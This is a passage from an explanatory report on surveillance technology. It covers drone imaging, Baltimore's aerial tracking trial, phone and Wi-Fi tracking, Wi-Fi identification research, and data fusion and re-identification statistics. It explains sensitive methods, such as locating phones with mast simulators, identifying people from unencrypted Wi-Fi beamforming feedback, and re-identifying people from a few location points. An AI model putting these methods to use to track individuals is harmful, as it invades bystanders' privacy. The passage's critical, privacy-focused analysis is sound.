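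This conflict is hard to avoid because differential privacy requires that results barely depend on any one person's data, and a search for one person is useful only if its results depend heavily on that person's data.

The total for repeated searches is also wrong. The paper gives an ε of at most 4 for 100 searches at 0.3 each, but its formula gives about 44. An ε of 4 lets probabilities change by a factor of up to 55, while an ε of 44 allows a 20-digit factor, which is effectively no protection.

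The paper's practical test is narrower than the guarantee. An attacker tried to tell from embeddings whether pictures had been in the training set, and was right 81.5 percent of the time without noise and 54.3 percent with it, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This protection is useful to people in the training data but does nothing for someone who walks past the cameras after training.

Even with correct calculations, the design would mainly protect people from an intruder who stole the embeddings or a curious user who probed the search tool. The operator could still use the cameras and search for one person's sightings, which is the purpose of the system. Limiting the operator would require other measures, such as deleting the embeddings every night so that nobody could use them to link a person's movements from one day to the next.

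## Aircraft and drones

Re-identification software has to work out who has reappeared after a gap between cameras. A camera on an aircraft can avoid the gap by keeping the whole route in view, but it shows each person in less detail because the same number of pixels covers more ground.

### How much ground one pixel covers

For a camera pointing straight down:

ground covered by one pixel = height × pixel size / focal length

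Pixel size is the width of one light-sensing cell on the camera's sensor, and a longer focal length gives more magnification. At 120 metres, close to the 400-foot limit for most American police drone flights, a camera with 2.4-micrometre pixels and a 24 mm focal length covers 120 × 0.0000024 / 0.024 = 0.012 metres, or 1.2 cm, per pixel. A face 16 cm wide is then about 13 pixels across. This resolution is enough to see that someone is there and the colour of their coat, but not enough for dependable face recognition. The 2014 edition of the international standard for video surveillance recommends 250 pixels per metre for identifying a stranger, or 40 pixels across the same face.

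Zooming in to 240 mm reduces the ground covered by each pixel to 0.12 cm and makes a face about 130 pixels wide. It also narrows the scene from 66 metres to 6.6, for a sensor 5,472 pixels across, and reduces the area covered by a factor of 100. Police drones therefore often carry a wide-angle camera for finding people and a narrow-angle one for looking at them closely.

A camera has to look at an angle to see a face or a license plate, so the formula must use the distance to the subject instead of the height. *Policy & Data Review of NOPD Drone Usage* (Romero and Whittington, 2026) reports that the Skydio X10, a common American police drone, can read plates from 800 feet (244 metres). The maker also claims it can identify an individual from more than 2,500 feet (The Intercept, 2026). If a plate needs about 4 mm per pixel to be legible, the same lens would give 1.25 cm per pixel at 2,500 feet,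 and a face would again be only 13 pixels wide. The company therefore probably uses "identify" to mean something weaker than recognising a face, unless its figure for plates is very cautious.

### Baltimore's surveillance planes

Wide-area imaging films a large part of a city at once. Baltimore police hired the Ohio company Persistent Surveillance Systems for a six-month trial of it that began on 1 May 2020. The company had flown over the city in 2016 without telling the public, and press reports of those flights caused a backlash. This time the police announced the flights beforehand, and Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, covered the $3.7 million cost, according to the Pulitzer Center.

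The best account of how the programme worked is an audit by New York University's Policing Project, attached to a court filing by Friedman, Heydari and Isaacs (2020), *Brief of the Policing Project as Amicus Curiae*. Each plane carried 12 cameras pointing at different angles. An onboard computer joined their pictures into one image of up to 268 million pixels, corrected the distortion and lined it up with a street map. The computer produced one image a second, which reached analysts on the ground three to five seconds later.

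When an image covered a square 4.5 miles on each side, one pixel was about 44 cm wide. (The audit gives 1.45 square feet per pixel, but its other figures fit only if each pixel was 1.45 feet wide.) A person appeared as one to a few pixels and a car as 15 to 20. At the 1.2 cm per pixel of the drone example, an image with the same number of pixels would cover a square less than 200 metres across.

The planes flew only in daylight and below the clouds. Baltimore had planned for three, but the trial began with one. A second joined in late June, and the third never flew. Nearly all flights followed two orbits, over the east and west of the city. The company expanded the orbits' coverage from 32 to 45 square miles. The city covers 92 square miles.

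People did the tracking by hand. A tracker clicked on a dot, the software moved one second forwards or backwards, and the tracker clicked again. Following someone for an hour took at least two hours of work. Automatic tracking would also have been difficult, because a car at 30 miles per hour moves about 30 pixels between images, roughly three times its own length, so the boxes drawn around it in consecutive images would not overlap. Cloud and traffic interrupted some tracks.

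Analysts could trace a car's movements before and after a shooting to see where it had come from and where it went. They noted each time it passed a police camera or plate reader, and detectives could look at that camera's footage from that moment. One tracked person passed more than 70 police cameras. In another case, a suspect's track led past a shop's camera, and detectives identified him by using face recognition on the video, then arrested him. Analysts also saw the dot representing one homicide suspect change from lighter than the asphalt to darker, and street cameras confirmed that he had changed his clothes. Re-identification software that relied on clothing could easily have lost him.

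The company limited the resolution partly to protect privacy, since nobody could recognise a person from one pixel. This gave little protection once analysts could link that pixel to cameras on the ground. Police could also look up where a plate reader had last recorded a known car and ask analysts to follow the car from there, which let them resume tracking after a night without flights. One report covered a vehicle's movements on three days and listed 11 places where it had stopped. In another case, police asked analysts to watch the home of a suspect's mother and track the vehicles that came and went.

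Police had told the public that tracks would lead to and from crime scenes. Friedman and colleagues concluded that requests like these went beyond the agreement with the company. They also found that the company would keep most of the images indefinitely, despite a promise to delete them after 45 days. Whenever detectives requested help with a crime and the planes had relevant footage, the company kept that whole day's images of everyone in view.

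### What the planes added to investigations

The trial covered murders, non-fatal shootings, armed robberies and carjackings. The city had 778 of these crimes in the first three months, but only 181 happened during flight hours and 96 in an area the planes were covering, according to police figures in the Daily Herald. Analysts worked on 81 cases, of which 17, or 21 percent, had led to an arrest, compared with 16 percent of the other 697. At that lower rate, the 81 cases would have produced about 13 arrests, and a difference of four could easily be chance.

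The research organisation RAND made a better comparison by leaving out crimes that police solved within a day, because many arrests in Baltimore happen at the scene or soon afterwards. Among the remaining crimes, police solved cases with aerial evidence at a rate seven percentage points higher than similar cases without it, according to RAND's *Preliminary Report Suggests Baltimore Aerial Investigation Research Pilot…* (2021). The difference was statistically significant and amounted to about 11 extra solved crimes. If the programme spent its full $3.7 million, each extra solved crime cost around $340,000.

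The planes provided evidence on only 10 percent of the crimes they were meant to help with. More planes and night flights would have raised that share, so the low figure is partly due to how the city ran the trial. It is less certain that the planes caused the seven-point difference. Crimes in daylight and clear weather may also have more witnesses and better street video. The company's 25 to 30 trackers and analysts also gathered street camera footage for detectives, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra staff. RAND noted that criminals might have shifted to hours when the planes weren't flying, or that the programme might have taken police time from other cases. RAND planned to examine citywide effects in a later report.

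Flights stopped on 31 October 2020, when the six months ended. The city cancelled the contract the following February, according to 1619 Education, and a federal appeals court later ruled the programme unconstitutional.

### From an emergency call to a drone overhead

Police now use most of their drones more narrowly. In a "drone as first responder" programme, they keep drones at fixed sites around a city and send them to emergency calls. CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder*, a guide from a US centre that evaluates police technology, describes the programme in Brookhaven, Georgia. An operator listens to the emergency call live and considers whether a drone would help and can get there safely. If so, a pilot on one of two rooftops launches it, and its video goes straight to supervisors and the officers on their way.

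Other departments use docks, which are weatherproof boxes that release the drone and recharge it when it returns. The drone can fly itself to an address, using a mobile network once it is out of the dock's radio range. An X10 flies at up to 35 miles per hour with its standard obstacle avoidance on, so a mile takes at least 103 seconds. Its battery lasts up to 40 minutes.

Software follows a person by detecting them in each frame and linking the detections, as it does with street cameras. It then turns the camera or moves the drone to keep the person near the centre of the picture. If the picture is 4,000 pixels wide and spans 60 degrees, the camera turns about three degrees to centre a person who is 200 pixels to the right. The software can lose someone under trees or in a crowd and then pick up the wrong person, and the drone may leave the scene to follow them.

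The Intercept reports that Skydio's chief executive demonstrated in 2025 how two officers could run eight drones that track license plates and automatically follow people. With four drones each, the officers would depend on the software to track whatever they weren't watching. After a Los Angeles drone returns to its dock, its video uploads automatically to the police evidence database, according to Drone News Africa (2026).

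### Response times and fair comparisons

Brookhaven's drones went to more than 1,700 calls in 2024. They arrived in 70 seconds on average, and before officers at 72 percent of the calls. In Chula Vista, California, which started the first such programme in 2018, police captain John English told the University of Virginia that drones "can be on scene in 90 seconds", which is a possible time, not an average. In Pearland, Texas, the former officer who started the drone programme says that drones arrive three to six minutes before officers and resolve 24 to 25 percent of calls by themselves (FAA's *Drone Debrief*).

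Drones plausibly arrive before officers, since they fly in a straight line and start close by. But the response times cover only calls for which police chose to send a drone, and Brookhaven's two sites cover only about half the city. The times also measure when a camera arrives. If someone needs first aid or has to be arrested, the officer's arrival time still matters, and a drone shortens it only if it frees up officers elsewhere.

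The share of calls resolved without officers is harder to interpret. A drone may show that a reported gun is a phone, or that the people in a noisy argument have left. Some of those calls might have closed without a visit or a drone, and a view from above can miss someone hurt indoors. A Chula Vista police study estimated that video had made a patrol unnecessary in 1,000 deployments. A fairer test would send drones to a random selection of suitable calls, then compare officers' time, injuries, arrests and repeat calls with those for the rest.

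Maftah (2026), in *Drone as First Responder Policy Review & Recommendations*, a presentation to Berkeley's police oversight board, found no peer-reviewed support for claims that drones save staff time or improve safety. Maftah also examined the share of crimes that San Francisco police solved. After drones were introduced, the yearly improvement in that share increased by 0.6 percentage points for crimes with many drone flights and by 5.9 points for crimes with few or none. The second increase was due entirely to a jump in solved arson cases, and without arson it becomes a decrease of 0.9 points. Maftah described the comparison as descriptive, and it is too unstable to support a conclusion for or against drones.

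### Flying beyond the pilot's sight

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) normally requires the pilot or an observer to be able to see the drone, which limits its range to about 1 to 1.5 miles. A waiver can extend that to three miles or more. Waivers used to take months, but the FAA simplified the process in April 2025 and now approves most applications within a week. It issued more than 950 waivers in the first eight months. The FAA proposed a general rule for out-of-sight flights in August 2025, but its account of police drones, updated in July 2026, still describes waivers.

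Nobody knows exactly how many departments send drones to calls. CJTTEC estimated that 1,700 agencies had drones and that several dozen had first-responder programmes. The second estimate is probably now far too low, even though waivers also go to fire and rescue services and one agency can hold several.

Police drone programmes can grow quickly. Los Angeles police made 3,510 flights from June to December 2025 and more than that in the first four months of 2026, according to LAist (2026). DroneXL (2026) reported that they plan to expand from 9 drones to 24 and have had two crashes.

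Smaller cities are also buying drones. Redmond, Oregon, agreed to pay $410,762 over five years for six Skydio drones, or nearly $14,000 a year for each. In October 2026, the city council in Peoria, Illinois, was due to consider a $13.8 million contract for police drones, according to Crow's Nest. A local television station said the spending also covered other crime-fighting technology, so the total may be a poor guide to the price of the drones. Fayetteville approved a deal in November that combined drones with body cameras. Such bundles make it harder for a council to accept one technology and reject the other.

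British police are developing similar programmes as part of a national effort to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight, according to Police Science magazine.

### Filming on the way, and over protests

A drone sent to a burglary passes over many people who have nothing to do with the crime. If the camera in the first example pointed straight down and recorded throughout a one-mile flight, it would film about 11 hectares of streets, gardens and roofs. Tilted towards the horizon, it would cover far more ground in less detail. In Law360's *Are New Police Drone Programs A Big Help Or Big Brother?*, Jay Stanley of the ACLU objects to police storing records of "everywhere your car has driven, everywhere you've walked". Frequent flights over the same neighbourhoods could contribute to such a history if police keep and search the video, though one short flight wouldn't produce one.

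Los Angeles police say that pilots turn on a drone's cameras only on arrival. Drone News Africa questions this because Skydio drones navigate with cameras. Both could be right, since a drone can use images to steer without saving them. An auditor could compare the start time of each recording with the drone's arrival time.

Cheap flights also encourage police to use drones for less urgent purposes. Maftah reports that 78 percent of San Francisco's drone flights were for property crime and that police also flew drones at the city's Pride celebrations. DroneXL (2026) reports that drones began circling the No Kings rally in Los Angeles at 2 p.m. on 28 March 2026, more than three hours before police ordered the crowd to disperse. Police launched drones 32 times that day, including nine times before the order. The flights are well documented because the data comes from the police and Skydio, but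 the data doesn't show what the cameras recorded or whether anyone tried to identify people.

Federal agencies have used larger aircraft. 404 Media reported in *DHS Flew Predator Drones Over LA Protests, Audio Shows* that the Department of Homeland Security flew two Predator drones over protests against immigration enforcement in Los Angeles in June 2025.

In *Curbs Needed on Police Drone Surveillance of Public Gatherings*, Stanley (2024) argues that aerial surveillance can discourage people from assembling. A live view can help police find an injured person in a crowd or keep an exit clear, but neither purpose requires storing the video for long. Los Angeles police store any recorded drone footage indefinitely, according to The Intercept. Berkeley's proposed policy would require footage to be deleted within 60 days unless it is evidence.

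## Tracking by phone and Wi-Fi signals

Radio signals work in the dark and pass through many walls, so they can be used to track people a camera can't see. One method follows a device that the person carries, usually a phone. Another, called Wi-Fi sensing, measures how a body disturbs radio signals, so it can work on someone who carries no device. Police have used phone tracking for decades, but nearly all the evidence that Wi-Fi sensing can recognise people comes from laboratories.

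### How a phone reveals its location

A phone connects to a mast to make calls or use mobile data, and the network operator records which mast served it. Masts typically have three sets of antennas, each covering a third of a circle. If coverage reaches one kilometre, a record of the mast and antenna places the phone within an area of about one square kilometre. The area is often smaller in a city centre and far larger in the countryside. Phones don't always use the nearest mast, so these records are poor evidence of which street someone was in.

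A 4G network can narrow the area where a phone might be by measuring how long its signal takes to reach the mast, in steps equivalent to 78 metres of distance. A phone one kilometre away is then somewhere on an arc about 78 metres deep and two kilometres long, which covers 0.16 square kilometres. Comparing signals at several masts can narrow the area further.

App location data is usually much more precise, because the phone works out its position from satellites and nearby Wi-Fi networks. It is typically accurate to within about five metres under an open sky, though errors can reach tens of metres indoors or between tall buildings. Some apps pass the coordinates to data brokers, along with an advertising identifier, a random code that the owner can reset or withhold. Resetting or withholding the code gives limited protection, because the place where a phone stays overnight is usually its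 owner's home. In a 2013 study of 1.5 million people's mast records, de Montjoye and colleagues found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95 percent of them. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that American police were searching brokers' data with a tool called Fog Reveal, sometimes without a warrant.

Phones also send short Wi-Fi and Bluetooth messages to find networks and accessories. Each message carries an address, which a receiver can detect when the device is nearby, generally within tens of metres. Records of the same address from a row of receivers can show the device's journey. In a four-week trial in 2016, Transport for London collected Wi-Fi data from 5.6 million devices at 54 Underground stations to learn which routes passengers took.

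Newer phones regularly change these addresses, so the same phone looks like a series of different ones. The protection is weaker once a phone joins a network, because it often gives that network the same made-up address on every visit. A café can therefore recognise a returning customer's phone, but two unrelated cafés can't easily match their records. Small differences in radio hardware could also identify a device. *CSI-RFF* (2026) describes a way to measure these differences, tested on eight network cards at unobstructed distances of up to 10 metres. Finding one phone among thousands in a street would be much harder.

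Police can also use a simulated phone mast, often called a Stingray or IMSI catcher. It imitates a real mast so that nearby phones connect and reveal the identifiers on their SIM cards. Officers then locate a phone by moving the equipment in the direction its signal gets stronger. In a 2015 drug case in New York, agents used mast records to find the right neighbourhood, then a simulator to find the building and finally the flat. Changing a phone's Wi-Fi address doesn't prevent this. 5G networks can encrypt the SIM identifier, but some simulators try to push phones onto older networks that don't.

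### Requests for every phone in an area

Police can use the same records even when they have no suspect. In a reverse search, they ask a company which phones were at a particular place at a particular time. A geofence request covers app location data, and a mast data request, or "tower dump", covers the operator's records.

Court records from a 2019 robbery at a credit union in Virginia show how a geofence request works. Police drew a circle with a radius of 150 metres and asked Google which devices had been inside it during a one-hour period. Google listed 19 devices without giving their owners' names. Police then obtained two hours of movements for nine of them, including movements outside the circle, and finally the account details for three. One of those accounts belonged to Okello Chatrie, whose legal challenge reached the Supreme Court.

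Google reported each position as a circle with an estimated 68 percent chance of containing the phone. In about one case in three, the phone would therefore be outside its circle, and a phone outside the police boundary could appear to be inside that boundary. The search also missed anyone who had not turned on Google's location history. Google announced in 2023 that it would move this history onto users' phones, which would leave the company unable to answer such requests. Police can still send these requests to other companies that store locations.

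A mast data request covers more ground and includes phones regardless of their app settings, so it usually returns data on far more bystanders. Police often narrow the results by comparing the phones recorded near several crime scenes. In 2010 the FBI obtained more than 150,000 phone numbers from masts near four rural bank robberies and looked for phones that had been near more than one of the robberies.

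Suppose 20,000 phones used the masts near one robbery, and 1 percent of them also used the masts near a second robbery when it happened. That leaves 200 phones. If 1 percent of those also used the masts near a third robbery when it happened, two remain. But a delivery driver or commuter could easily be near all three, so a phone that matches all three may still belong to a bystander. The results also leave out any robber who left their phone at home.

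### How a body changes a Wi-Fi signal

A signal from a router reaches a laptop directly and also by bouncing off walls, furniture and people. The combined effect at frequency f is:

H(f) = Σ a_k · exp(−j2πfτ_k)

Here a_k is the strength of the signal along path k and τ_k is its travel time. The exponential turns that delay into a phase, which is the point the wave has reached in its cycle, and j is the square root of −1. Waves reinforce each other when they arrive in step and partly cancel when they don't. Channel state information (CSI) consists of measurements of H at many frequencies.

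Suppose the direct signal has a strength of 1 and the signal reflected off someone walking has a strength of 0.3. When the two arrive in step, the total is 1.3. At 5 GHz each wave is 6 cm long, so lengthening the reflected path by 3 cm puts the signals out of step and reduces the total to 0.7. The reflected signal travels to the body and away from it, so the person may have to move only 1.5 cm to add those 3 cm. At a normal walking speed, the total strength can rise and fall up to 47 times a second. Legs, arms and torso move at different speeds, so each adds its own pattern.

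To measure H, the receiver compares a known pattern at the start of each Wi-Fi transmission with what arrived. It repeats this for each frequency and pair of antennas. Software may then remove outliers and correct for timing differences between the two devices. A neural network turns a few seconds of these measurements into an embedding, which the system can compare with stored embeddings, as in face recognition. Some systems instead choose directly from a fixed list of people.

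### WhoFi and BFId

*WhoFi* (Avola, Emam and colleagues, 2025) identified people by comparing embeddings of Wi-Fi signals. It used existing recordings of 14 people taking short walks in a test area with two ordinary routers. Each person was recorded 60 times, wearing a T-shirt, then a coat as well, then a backpack too. The top match was the right person in 95.5 percent of searches, compared with about 7 percent for guessing, and mean average precision was 88.4 percent. Avola and colleagues suggest that bones and organs contribute to each person's signature, but this test cannot separate their effect from that of build or gait. They also call the method privacy-preserving because it takes no pictures, but recognising people can itself invade their privacy.

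*BFId* (Todt, Morsbach and Strufe, 2025) treats the same ability as an attack on privacy. The experiment, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, used beamforming feedback, which is a device's report of how a test signal arrived. A modern router needs this report to steer its signal towards a phone or laptop. *Path to Diversity* (2026) explains that the report keeps the best directions for steering and discards signal strength and absolute phase. Devices send the report unencrypted, so anyone in range can record it with an ordinary Wi-Fi card and no network password, whereas recording full CSI requires modified software that works on only a few cards.

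The Karlsruhe team recorded 197 people, with an average age of 23, walking past receivers in four positions, one of them in the next room. Each person walked normally 40 times, and also walked fast, through a turnstile, with a backpack and with a crate of bottles. Because of technical faults, the feedback was usable for only 161 people. After training on 80 percent of the normal walks, the network identified the right person in 99.5 percent of the remaining normal walks. Accuracy was only slightly lower for the receiver in the next room, and the network still recognised people reliably when they carried things or walked fast. The same approach was right 82.4 percent of the time with CSI from 170 people.

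Each participant's training and test walks came from the same visit, which lasted up to an hour, so the network could have learned to recognise conditions during that visit instead of the person. Todt and colleagues tested this by giving it recordings of the empty room from just before or after someone's visit. The network's top two guesses included that person 2.3 percent of the time, close to the 1.2 percent expected by chance. This is good evidence that the network had not simply memorised the state of the room. It doesn't rule out that the network relied on clothes or shoes, and checking that would require a second visit on another day.

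It is also unclear how much the network relies on gait. The devices sent about ten reports a second, too few to follow the fastest changes in the signal, and removing many of the reports barely reduced accuracy. The network may rely more on the person's build, or on slower patterns as the person crosses the room.

Todt and colleagues worry that Wi-Fi networks could identify people who leave their phones at home when they go to a protest. A café's network could learn how a regular customer affects the signal when they have their phone with them, then recognise them when they don't.

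### New rooms, strangers and groups

No independent team appears to have repeated the BFId experiment, but several 2026 papers tested related systems under harder conditions. *ARGUS* (Bhatia, Kocheta and colleagues, 2026) used CSI recordings of 154 people in a 3-by-4-metre room, with the equipment about a metre away. People kept still in most of the recordings. The system identified the right person 84.9 percent of the time from a minute of signal.

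When the system misidentified someone from a six-second recording, it chose a person with a neighbouring participant number 62 percent of the time, compared with 1.3 percent expected by chance. If the numbers follow the order of recording, the system had probably learned something about the equipment or room at the time.

Bhatia and colleagues also left 31 people out of training to test whether the system could tell strangers from enrolled people. Its confidence was higher for an enrolled person than for a stranger only about three times in four, compared with half the time by chance. BFId's network cannot reject strangers, because it always matches a person to someone in its training data.

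Groups cause a different problem because everyone's reflections mix. *Why Commodity WiFi Sensors Fail at Multi-Person Gait Identification* (Custance, Khan and Parkinson, 2026) tested six ways of separating them, using cheap ESP32 sensors in scenes with up to ten people. Accuracy was between 39 and 56 percent. The tests used only signal strength, so the limit applies to cheap equipment, and better hardware might do more. Averages can also hide large differences between people. *SoK* (Braga, Rocha and colleagues, 2025), a review of Wi-Fi biometrics, found that the risk of error can be concentrated on a few users.

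*Enabling Versatile Human Sensing through Wi-Fi Beamforming Feedback* (2026) describes BeamLens, a system that lost only a few points in rooms it had not trained on.

| System | Familiar conditions | Change | Accuracy after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFId, identity | 99.5% | Receiver in another position | Mostly under 5%, just over 25% at best |
| Argus, identities of six people | about 95% | New room | 14–28% |
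| BeamLens, general sensing | 90–91% | New room | 87–88% |

The Argus figures come from a different set of recordings, with up to five people present at once. An answer counted as correct only if the system was right about all six people who might be present, so the test was stricter than naming one person. BeamLens performed a task that is easier to transfer to a new room. Its tests included estimating body posture, and they also covered people left out of training, whom it could not have named. Its results suggest that Wi-Fi sensing can still work in a new room, but they don't show that a system that learns to identify someone in one room can recognize them in another.

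All these difficulties would occur together in a city. Suppose a café's system has learned to recognise 161 regular customers, and 2,000 people walk past in a day, 50 of them regulars. If it recognises 90 percent of those regulars and mistakes 5 percent of the strangers for regulars, it makes 45 correct identifications and about 98 wrong ones. These rates are invented, but they show why 99.5 percent accuracy among known people can't be assumed to hold on a street.

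The system would also have to relearn each person at each site. BFId stayed above 90 percent accurate when it trained on only 20 percent of the normal walks, about eight per person. At that rate, 161 people at 1,000 receiver positions would require nearly 1.3 million labelled walks. More training data can help with a new room, where Argus reached 82 to 93 percent after training on 376 recordings made there. This kind of tracking is therefore much more realistic in an office or café with regular visitors than across a whole city.

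### The Wi-Fi sensing standard and home products

Until recently, most Wi-Fi sensing relied on companies' own methods, according to Sahoo, Ropitault and colleagues in *Sensing Performance of the IEEE 802.11bf Protocol*. They expect the new 802.11bf standard to make Wi-Fi sensing widespread. The engineering body IEEE published the standard in September 2025. It covers frequencies between 1 and 7.125 GHz and above 45 GHz (IEEE, 2025).

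The 802.11bf standard lets one device request that others take part in sensing, schedule the measurements, collect the results and end the session. The device can also request that a router arrange the measurements for it. To reduce traffic, devices can report only when the signal has changed by more than a set amount. Separate software has to interpret the measurements, but the standard could still make identification systems easier to build, since developers would get regular measurements from different brands of equipment.

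Todt and colleagues criticised the planned standard for having no privacy protections. The published version includes protected forms of several sensing messages, which should make them harder to eavesdrop on. But this would not by itself encrypt the ordinary beamforming feedback that BFId used, or stop a network's owner from analysing the network's own measurements. A separate privacy amendment, 802.11bi, came out on 23 October 2026, according to the IEEE 802.11 Working Group. Many older devices without it will probably stay in use for years.

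Some homes already have Wi-Fi sensing. The American internet provider Comcast offers its customers WiFi Motion, which detects movement between its router and stationary devices such as printers. WiZ's SpaceSense uses signals between smart lights to turn them on when someone enters. Both products detect motion, and the companies don't claim that they identify anyone. IEEE lists home security, energy management and care for older people among the uses it expects for Wi-Fi sensing.

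There is no documented case of police using Wi-Fi sensing to identify or track people. They have used handheld radars, which also need no device on the person and can detect movement, even breathing, through walls. USA Today reported in 2015 that at least 50 American law enforcement agencies had these radars, which show that someone is inside but not who. Home motion records could also become evidence without police installing anything, because Comcast's terms allow it to disclose WiFi Motion data in connection with a law enforcement investigation.

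## Joining sensor records into one search system

Data fusion means joining records from different sensors and databases into one account of a person, vehicle or place, and it needs no new cameras. For example, a motion record from someone's home shows little more than that somebody moved, but combined with a plate reading from the end of the street and a phone record from the same minute, it can show who came home and when. Most of the work is matching times, places and names, and mistakes in matching are hard to notice later.

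### From separate records to one timeline

The software first converts all the records to a common clock and map. If a shop's camera clock runs 40 seconds fast, the timeline will place a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour more than 500 metres from where it really was. Each position also needs a margin of error, because a plate reading places a car within sight of a particular camera, while a phone mast record may place a phone anywhere in a square kilometre. If the software stores both as exact points, a phone can seem to have been in a particular car when it was only in the same district.

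The next step, record linkage, is deciding which records concern the same person or vehicle. License plates make this fairly easy for cars. People are harder to match because databases contain different spellings of their names and old addresses. The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published the standard method in 1969. For each field, such as surname, it uses two probabilities: m, the chance that the field agrees when both records concern the same person, and u, the chance that it agrees when they concern different people. Agreement multiplies the odds of a true match by m/u, and disagreement multiplies them by (1 − m)/(1 − u).

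Suppose an analyst compares a police case file with a commercial database of a million people, one of whom is the right person. Before any comparison, the odds that a given entry is the right one are about one to a million. One entry matches the file on surname and date of birth but has a different address.

| Field | m | u | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surname agrees | 0.95 | 0.004 | 237.5 |
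| Date of birth agrees | 0.97 | 0.00005 | 19,400 |
| Address differs | 0.80 | 0.001 | 0.2 |

Multiplying these together and dividing by a million gives odds of about 0.92 to 1, or a 48 percent chance that the entry is the right person. If the address had also matched, the chance would be over 99.9 percent. These probabilities are invented, but large databases contain many pairs of strangers who share a name and birthday. The multiplication also assumes the fields are independent, which is far from true for twins, who share a surname, a date of birth and often an address.

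Linking a car to a name usually requires a vehicle registration database. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), by the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, explains that in Washington state, searching the licensing department's records by full or partial plate can identify the registered owner, and plate readers show where the car has been. But the software cannot determine from the plate whether the owner was driving.

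Once the records are joined, police can search them or set alerts. An ordinary search starts from a known plate or name. A reverse search, like the geofence requests for phones, starts from a place, time or behaviour. Alerts can be frequent. Flock Safety's *Dunwoody GA PD*, a page of figures for a suburb of Atlanta, shows 614,570 vehicles and 103,266 matches with lists of wanted plates in 30 days, or over 3,400 matches a day. One of the lists comes from Georgia's revenue department, so many matches probably concern matters such as lapsed registration. One car can also cause several matches.

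### Four places and times

Removing names from location records gives limited protection, because few people go to the same places at the same times. In *Unique in the Crowd*, the 2013 study of mast records, de Montjoye and colleagues picked random points from one person's record and checked whether anyone else's record contained all of them. The records covered 15 months, with times to the nearest hour. Four points singled out 95 percent of people, and two singled out more than half.

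Khaled El Emam and colleagues argued that such results came from using small datasets. They estimated that among about 20 million people, four points would single out only 1 percent. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) tested the method behind that estimate on records from a million people. The method assumes that everyone who isn't unique matches exactly one other person in the data.

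In a sample of 200,000 of those people, two points singled out 86 percent. The sample contains a fifth of the million, so a person with a twin looks unique whenever the sample leaves out the twin, which happens 80 percent of the time. If x is the share who are truly unique among the million, then:

x + 0.8(1 − x) = 0.86, so x = 0.30

The measured share was 69 percent, more than twice as high. With four points it was 98 percent. For a country of 60 million, Farzanehfar and colleagues estimate that four points would single out 93 percent of people, with a lower bound of 22 percent. The higher estimate may be too high, because their model gives about 99 percent for 20 million people, slightly above what they measured among one million, although uniqueness should fall as a dataset grows. Even the lower bound is far above El Emam's 1 percent.

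Results also vary between places. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports that four points singled out nearly 75 percent of people in phone records from the Chinese city of Shenzhen, and that more points raised the share only to about 80 percent. In *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025) found that a few observations were often enough to single out one person among 100,000 in Japan. The dataset's publisher had hidden the city and the dates, but Mishra and colleagues recovered both. Comparing crowded areas with population maps pointed to Nagoya, and the quiet weekdays matched public holidays only if the records began on 15 September 2019.

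Singling out a record does not by itself identify its owner. The uniqueness tests take their points from the record itself, so the points always match. Someone who takes them from another source, such as social media posts, has to deal with missing places and wrong times. *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* (2018) describes a comparison of seven matching methods in which the best identified only about 20 percent of people. Matching is much easier when there are few candidates. *Towards matching user mobility traces in large-scale datasets* (2017) cites an early experiment that identified over 80 percent of people from their traces, with only 100 volunteers to choose from. Police using plate readers have an easier job than these researchers because they can look up the car's registration.

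### When coincidences look like evidence

Detectives often search for a vehicle that was near several related crimes. Suppose an area has N = 200,000 vehicles, each with a 1 percent chance (p = 0.01) of being near a given scene at the time of the crime. If those chances are independent, the expected number that were near all of k scenes is:

N × p^k

About 2,000 vehicles were near the first scene, and about 20 were near the first two. The expected number of innocent drivers near all three is 0.2, which leaves an 18 percent chance that at least one was. If detectives think the offender's car is as likely to be in the records as not, a single car that fits has a one in six chance of being a coincidence.

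Shared commuting routes make coincidences much more common. Suppose the three crimes happened beside the same main road during rush hour, and 2,000 of the vehicles commute on that road. Each commuter has a 50 percent chance of being near each scene. The other 198,000 vehicles each have about a 0.5 percent chance, so the average chance is still 1 percent.

| Scenes | Expected vehicles if chances are independent | With a shared commuting route |
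|---|---|---|
| One | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Two | 20 | about 505 |
| Three | 0.2 | about 250 |

Nearly all of the 250 are commuters. A detective who uses the first calculation would think a match with all three scenes was strong evidence, even though hundreds of innocent drivers might fit. The detective can check this by running the same search for the same places and hours on days when no crime happened. If that search returns as many vehicles, the match is weak evidence.

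The same problem affects searches for cars that travel together. According to the ACLU, Flock sells a "Convoy Search" for vehicles "frequently seen together" and another search for vehicles seen at several places. The ACLU objects that such tools use the cameras "to generate suspicion". Finding real convoys can help police investigate organised theft, but commuters can look like convoys too. *Flock was founded in Atlanta* (Rose and Hurley, 2026) describes a man who passes 22 cameras on his six-mile drive home. On a route like that, neighbours who keep the same hours could build up a long history of shared sightings.

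If 600 commuters pass a camera at random times between 8:00 and 8:20 every working day, any two of them will pass within a minute of each other on 1 − (19/20)² = 9.75 percent of days. Over 21 working days, they have about a 5 percent chance of doing so at least five times. A search for cars seen together on at least five days a month would therefore link each commuter to about 28 strangers. Requiring matches at several cameras on different roads would reduce these chance links, but not among people who drive the same route to work.

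### Flock's sharing network

Sharing between police departments makes these searches much larger. Each Flock customer has its own network of cameras and can keep the records to itself or share them with chosen agencies, agencies within a certain distance, or agencies across the state or country. Businesses and neighbourhood associations can also share their cameras' records with police. Flock told researchers that these private customers cannot search police records, according to the University of Washington Center for Human Rights.

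Police have a strong reason to choose the widest setting, because departments that share nationally can search the records of other agencies across the country, according to an ACLU of Georgia opinion article in AJC (2026). Flock told Senator Ron Wyden that 75 percent of its police customers had joined the national search (Stanley, 2025, *Flock Can Share Driver-Surveillance Data Even When Police Departments Opt Out*). About 140,000 people use Flock's data each month, the company told AJC (2026).

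WIRED found that Alpharetta, another suburb of Atlanta, shared its records with more than 2,000 outside organisations. Tech Brew's *How 1 town's Flock data reached 459 agencies* lists colleges, airports and Florida's Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission among them. A town council that approves a few dozen cameras to catch local car thieves may therefore also be letting police a thousand miles away search the cameras' records.

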